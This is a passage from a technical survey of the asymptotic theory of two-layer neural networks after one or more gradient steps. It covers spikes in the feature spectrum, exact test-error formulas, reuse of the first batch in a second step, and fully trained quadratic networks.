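|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | 1 | linear |
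| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | 2 | quadratic |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13.3 | 3 | cubic |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 13.3 to 15.8 | 4 | quartic |

The theorem on training error with ℓ spikes requires a₁, …, a_ℓ all to be nonzero. The coefficient a₁ makes the gradient step informative, and a_k then produces the spike of degree k. ReLU, shifted to mean 0, meets the condition for two spikes but not for three, because a₃ = 0. For tanh, a₂ = 0, so the quadratic spike never appears. According to the expansion, a zero coefficient removes only its own spike, so tanh still has a cubic spike when α exceeds 1/3.

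Moniri and colleagues also computed the limiting test error for one and two spikes. The first spike lowers the error by a multiple of b₁²A, and the second lowers it further by a multiple of b₂²A². Neither multiplier depends on the target. The powers of A appear because when two directions have squared cosine A, their degree-k Hermite polynomials have squared correlation A^k. A poorly aligned q therefore reduces the improvement from higher degrees most. If b₁ = 0, the step brings no improvement.

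The formula for the training loss also shows that, even with perfect alignment, the second spike removes only two thirds of the loss caused by the quadratic part of the target. This is because the new feature is t² rather than t² − 1, and the best multiple of t² captures two thirds of the variance of t² − 1. Adding an intercept to the regression should recover the rest.

In theory, the error stays constant inside each window and jumps at its edges. The windows are narrow at realistic sizes, as the second column of the table shows. Moniri and colleagues simulated shifted ReLU with n = 1,000, d = 500 and p = 300, and at α = 0.29 two singular values lay outside the bulk. They then compared two targets, one linear with noise of variance 1 and the other noiseless with a quadratic part of variance 1. The errors fell in both cases up to α = 1/4 and then separated, as predicted, but they caution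 that convergence can be slow.

### Exact errors at the largest step size

The number of spikes grows without limit as α approaches ½, so at η of order √d a finite list of them no longer describes the features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, instead condition on t, the position of the input along the spike. Suppose for simplicity that all starting output weights are equal, so every neuron has the same shift s. Then

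φ(wⱼ·x + st) ≈ a₀(t) + a₁(t)wⱼ·x + √r(t)·zⱼ,

where a₀(t), a₁(t) and r(t) are the Hermite coefficients and residual of the shifted activation φ(· + st), and the zⱼ are independent Gaussians. The form is that of Wen and colleagues' conditional model, with the direction that training has strengthened in place of the target's.

The network can learn only linear functions of the other directions. Along t it can combine two functions, a₀(t) and t·a₁(t), and the distance from f to their combinations is a lower bound on the network's error. If the starting output weights take k different values, there are generally 2k such functions. Both φ and the trained network are odd in this analysis, so the network cannot learn any even part of the target.

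Cui and colleagues obtained the test error from a set of equations for a few scalars. They simulated tanh networks with p = 2,000 and a sine target, for which the best linear predictor has an error of 0.064. The error was well above that value for the untrained network and below it for networks with a trained first layer. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones.

The derivation of this formula uses the replica method and replaces the non-spike part of the trained weights with fresh random weights of the right size. Neither step is proved. When the first batch has order p samples, the non-spike part contains a remainder of the gradient that depends on the data and is not small at this step size.

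Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, show that the replacement is only an approximation for such a batch, because the remainder is larger in some directions than in others. If the first batch has at least p^(1+ε) samples for some ε > 0, the remainder vanishes in operator norm and the spike points exactly along u. For this case they prove a deterministic equivalent for the resolvent and an exact expression for the test error.

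Dandi and colleagues first average over the fresh samples with the starting weights fixed, then over those weights. The damping factor 1 + δ, a single number for the untrained network, now depends on the sample's position t along the spike, and the equations contain averages over t. To obtain the test error, they group the neurons by starting output weight and add the labels and each group's mean output to the matrix of features before forming the resolvent.

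| Analysis | Step size | First batch | Result for the test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | bounded | order p | exact formula, proved for odd φ |
| Ba and colleagues | order √d | order p | upper bound |
| Moniri and colleagues | d^α, α < 1/3, α ≠ 1/4 | order p | exact formula for one and two spikes |
| Cui and colleagues | order √d | order p | scalar equations, not proved |
| Dandi and colleagues | order √d | at least p^(1+ε) | exact formula, proved for odd φ |

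Dandi and colleagues' theorem requires the initial output weights to take finitely many values, which excludes the Gaussian weights used by Ba and colleagues. In Dandi and colleagues' simulation with 2,048 ReLU neurons and a tanh target, the test error dropped markedly when the weights took two or four values instead of one. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not an odd function, so the close match between theory and simulation is only numerical evidence.

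They also found that the largest step changes the bulk of the feature spectrum, whereas smaller steps only add spikes. In their example, the largest step gave the bulk a wider range and a longer tail. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the one-step setting to inputs drawn from several structured Gaussian clusters.

### A second step, and the value of old data

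Moniri and Hassani (2026) add a second gradient step in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*. The two step sizes grow like d^α₁ and d^α₂, with both exponents below ½. The second gradient contains the slope φ′ at the shifted input, and expanding it produces powers of the first shift. By the same counting as before, the k-th power survives if k(½ − α₁) ≤ α₂, so the number of outliers depends on the integer part of α₂/(½ − α₁), which is 2 if both exponents are 0.35.

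The direction that belongs to the k-th power is the average of y(q·x)^k·x over the second batch. If this batch is new, q carries no information about a target with b₁ = 0, and the second step learns nothing about it either. If the second step reuses the first batch, q already contains each sample's own label, since

q·xᵢ ≈ (p/n)yᵢ + contributions from other samples.

The average then includes terms in y²x, and y² can have a linear part even if y has none. For f = h₂ + h₃, with h₂ and h₃ the normalised Hermite polynomials, b₁ is 0 but the average of y²(u·x) is 2√3. Moniri and Hassani prove that with suitable step sizes, reusing the data lets the network find directions that a fresh batch would miss. For an even target, the average of yᵏx is still 0 for every k, so reusing the data does not help in this way. Their theorem describes the weights for polynomial activations but does not give a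 test error.

Training for more than one step requires other methods. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) treats the trained weights as the starting matrix plus one spike per update. It describes how the spikes depend on the starting matrix with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting neurons with the random history of a typical one. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) gives formulas for both errors at each iteration of gradient descent.

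More training also creates spikes that don't help. According to *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), training on a stream of new samples produces outlying directions orthogonal to the target, even though nothing in the data favours them.

### Training the first layer to the end

For quadratic activations there is an exact theory of the fully trained network. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, fix all output weights at the same value and train only W, the reverse of a random features model. The number of samples is of order p². With φ(t) = t², centred, the output is

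ŷ(x) = (xᵀSx − tr S)/√p, with S = WᵀW/√(pd).

The training loss is convex in S, though not in W. If d is at least p, every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues is a possible S, so optimising over these matrices directly gives the same minimum as optimising over W. A penalty on the squared size of W becomes a penalty on tr S, the sum of its eigenvalues.

The main difference from ridge regression on the products of coordinates is that the penalty is on the sum of the eigenvalues, not the sum of their squares. This penalty sets many eigenvalues to exactly 0, so the trained network behaves like a narrower one.

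The fitted S is no longer a linear function of the labels, and a resolvent no longer gives the errors. Erba and colleagues replace each matrix xxᵀ − I by a Gaussian symmetric matrix and analyse the resulting problem with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose behaviour at large size follows a few scalar equations. Random matrix theory then describes the fitted S. Its eigenvalues are those of the target's matrix plus symmetric Gaussian noise, each reduced by a threshold and set to 0 if the result is negative. Two scalar equations determine the noise level and the threshold, which together give the training and test errors.

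The errors are the same for every width d ≥ p once the penalty is rescaled to match. If the target is a noiseless quadratic network with 0.2p neurons, the equations give exact recovery from about 0.26p² samples as the penalty goes to 0. Ridgeless regression on all products of coordinates needs 0.5p² samples. The target has about 0.18p² free parameters. With label noise and a weak penalty, the test error peaks at the sample size where the network can no longer fit every label.

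The theorem describes global minima with a positive penalty. When d ≥ p, every local minimum of the loss is global, so if gradient descent converges to a minimum, that minimum is global. In simulations with p = 300 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the measured test errors agreed with the theory even where they were very small.

Narrower networks are harder to analyse because S then has limited rank. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) derive equations for the whole course of training at any width proportional to p. At long times, training behaves like gradient flow towards the target's matrix plus noise from the finite sample and the labels. Networks behave like wide ones down to a width somewhat below p. In networks narrower than that, the error depends on the width, and training can end at a higher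 loss. Parts of this analysis rest on simplifying assumptions and a conjectured Gaussian equivalence, both of which the simulations support.

Results for other activations are less complete. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) starts from the limit of infinite width with fixed data, where training follows a deterministic equation for the distribution of the weights. For targets that depend on a few directions, earlier papers proved that a number of samples proportional to p is enough for some trained networks, but according to *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the sharp thresholds were unknown before its analysis.

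*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) cites calculations of the lowest error any method could achieve with general activations and widths proportional to p, when the number of samples is proportional to the number of weights. According to Martin and colleagues, it is still an open question whether gradient descent reaches that error.
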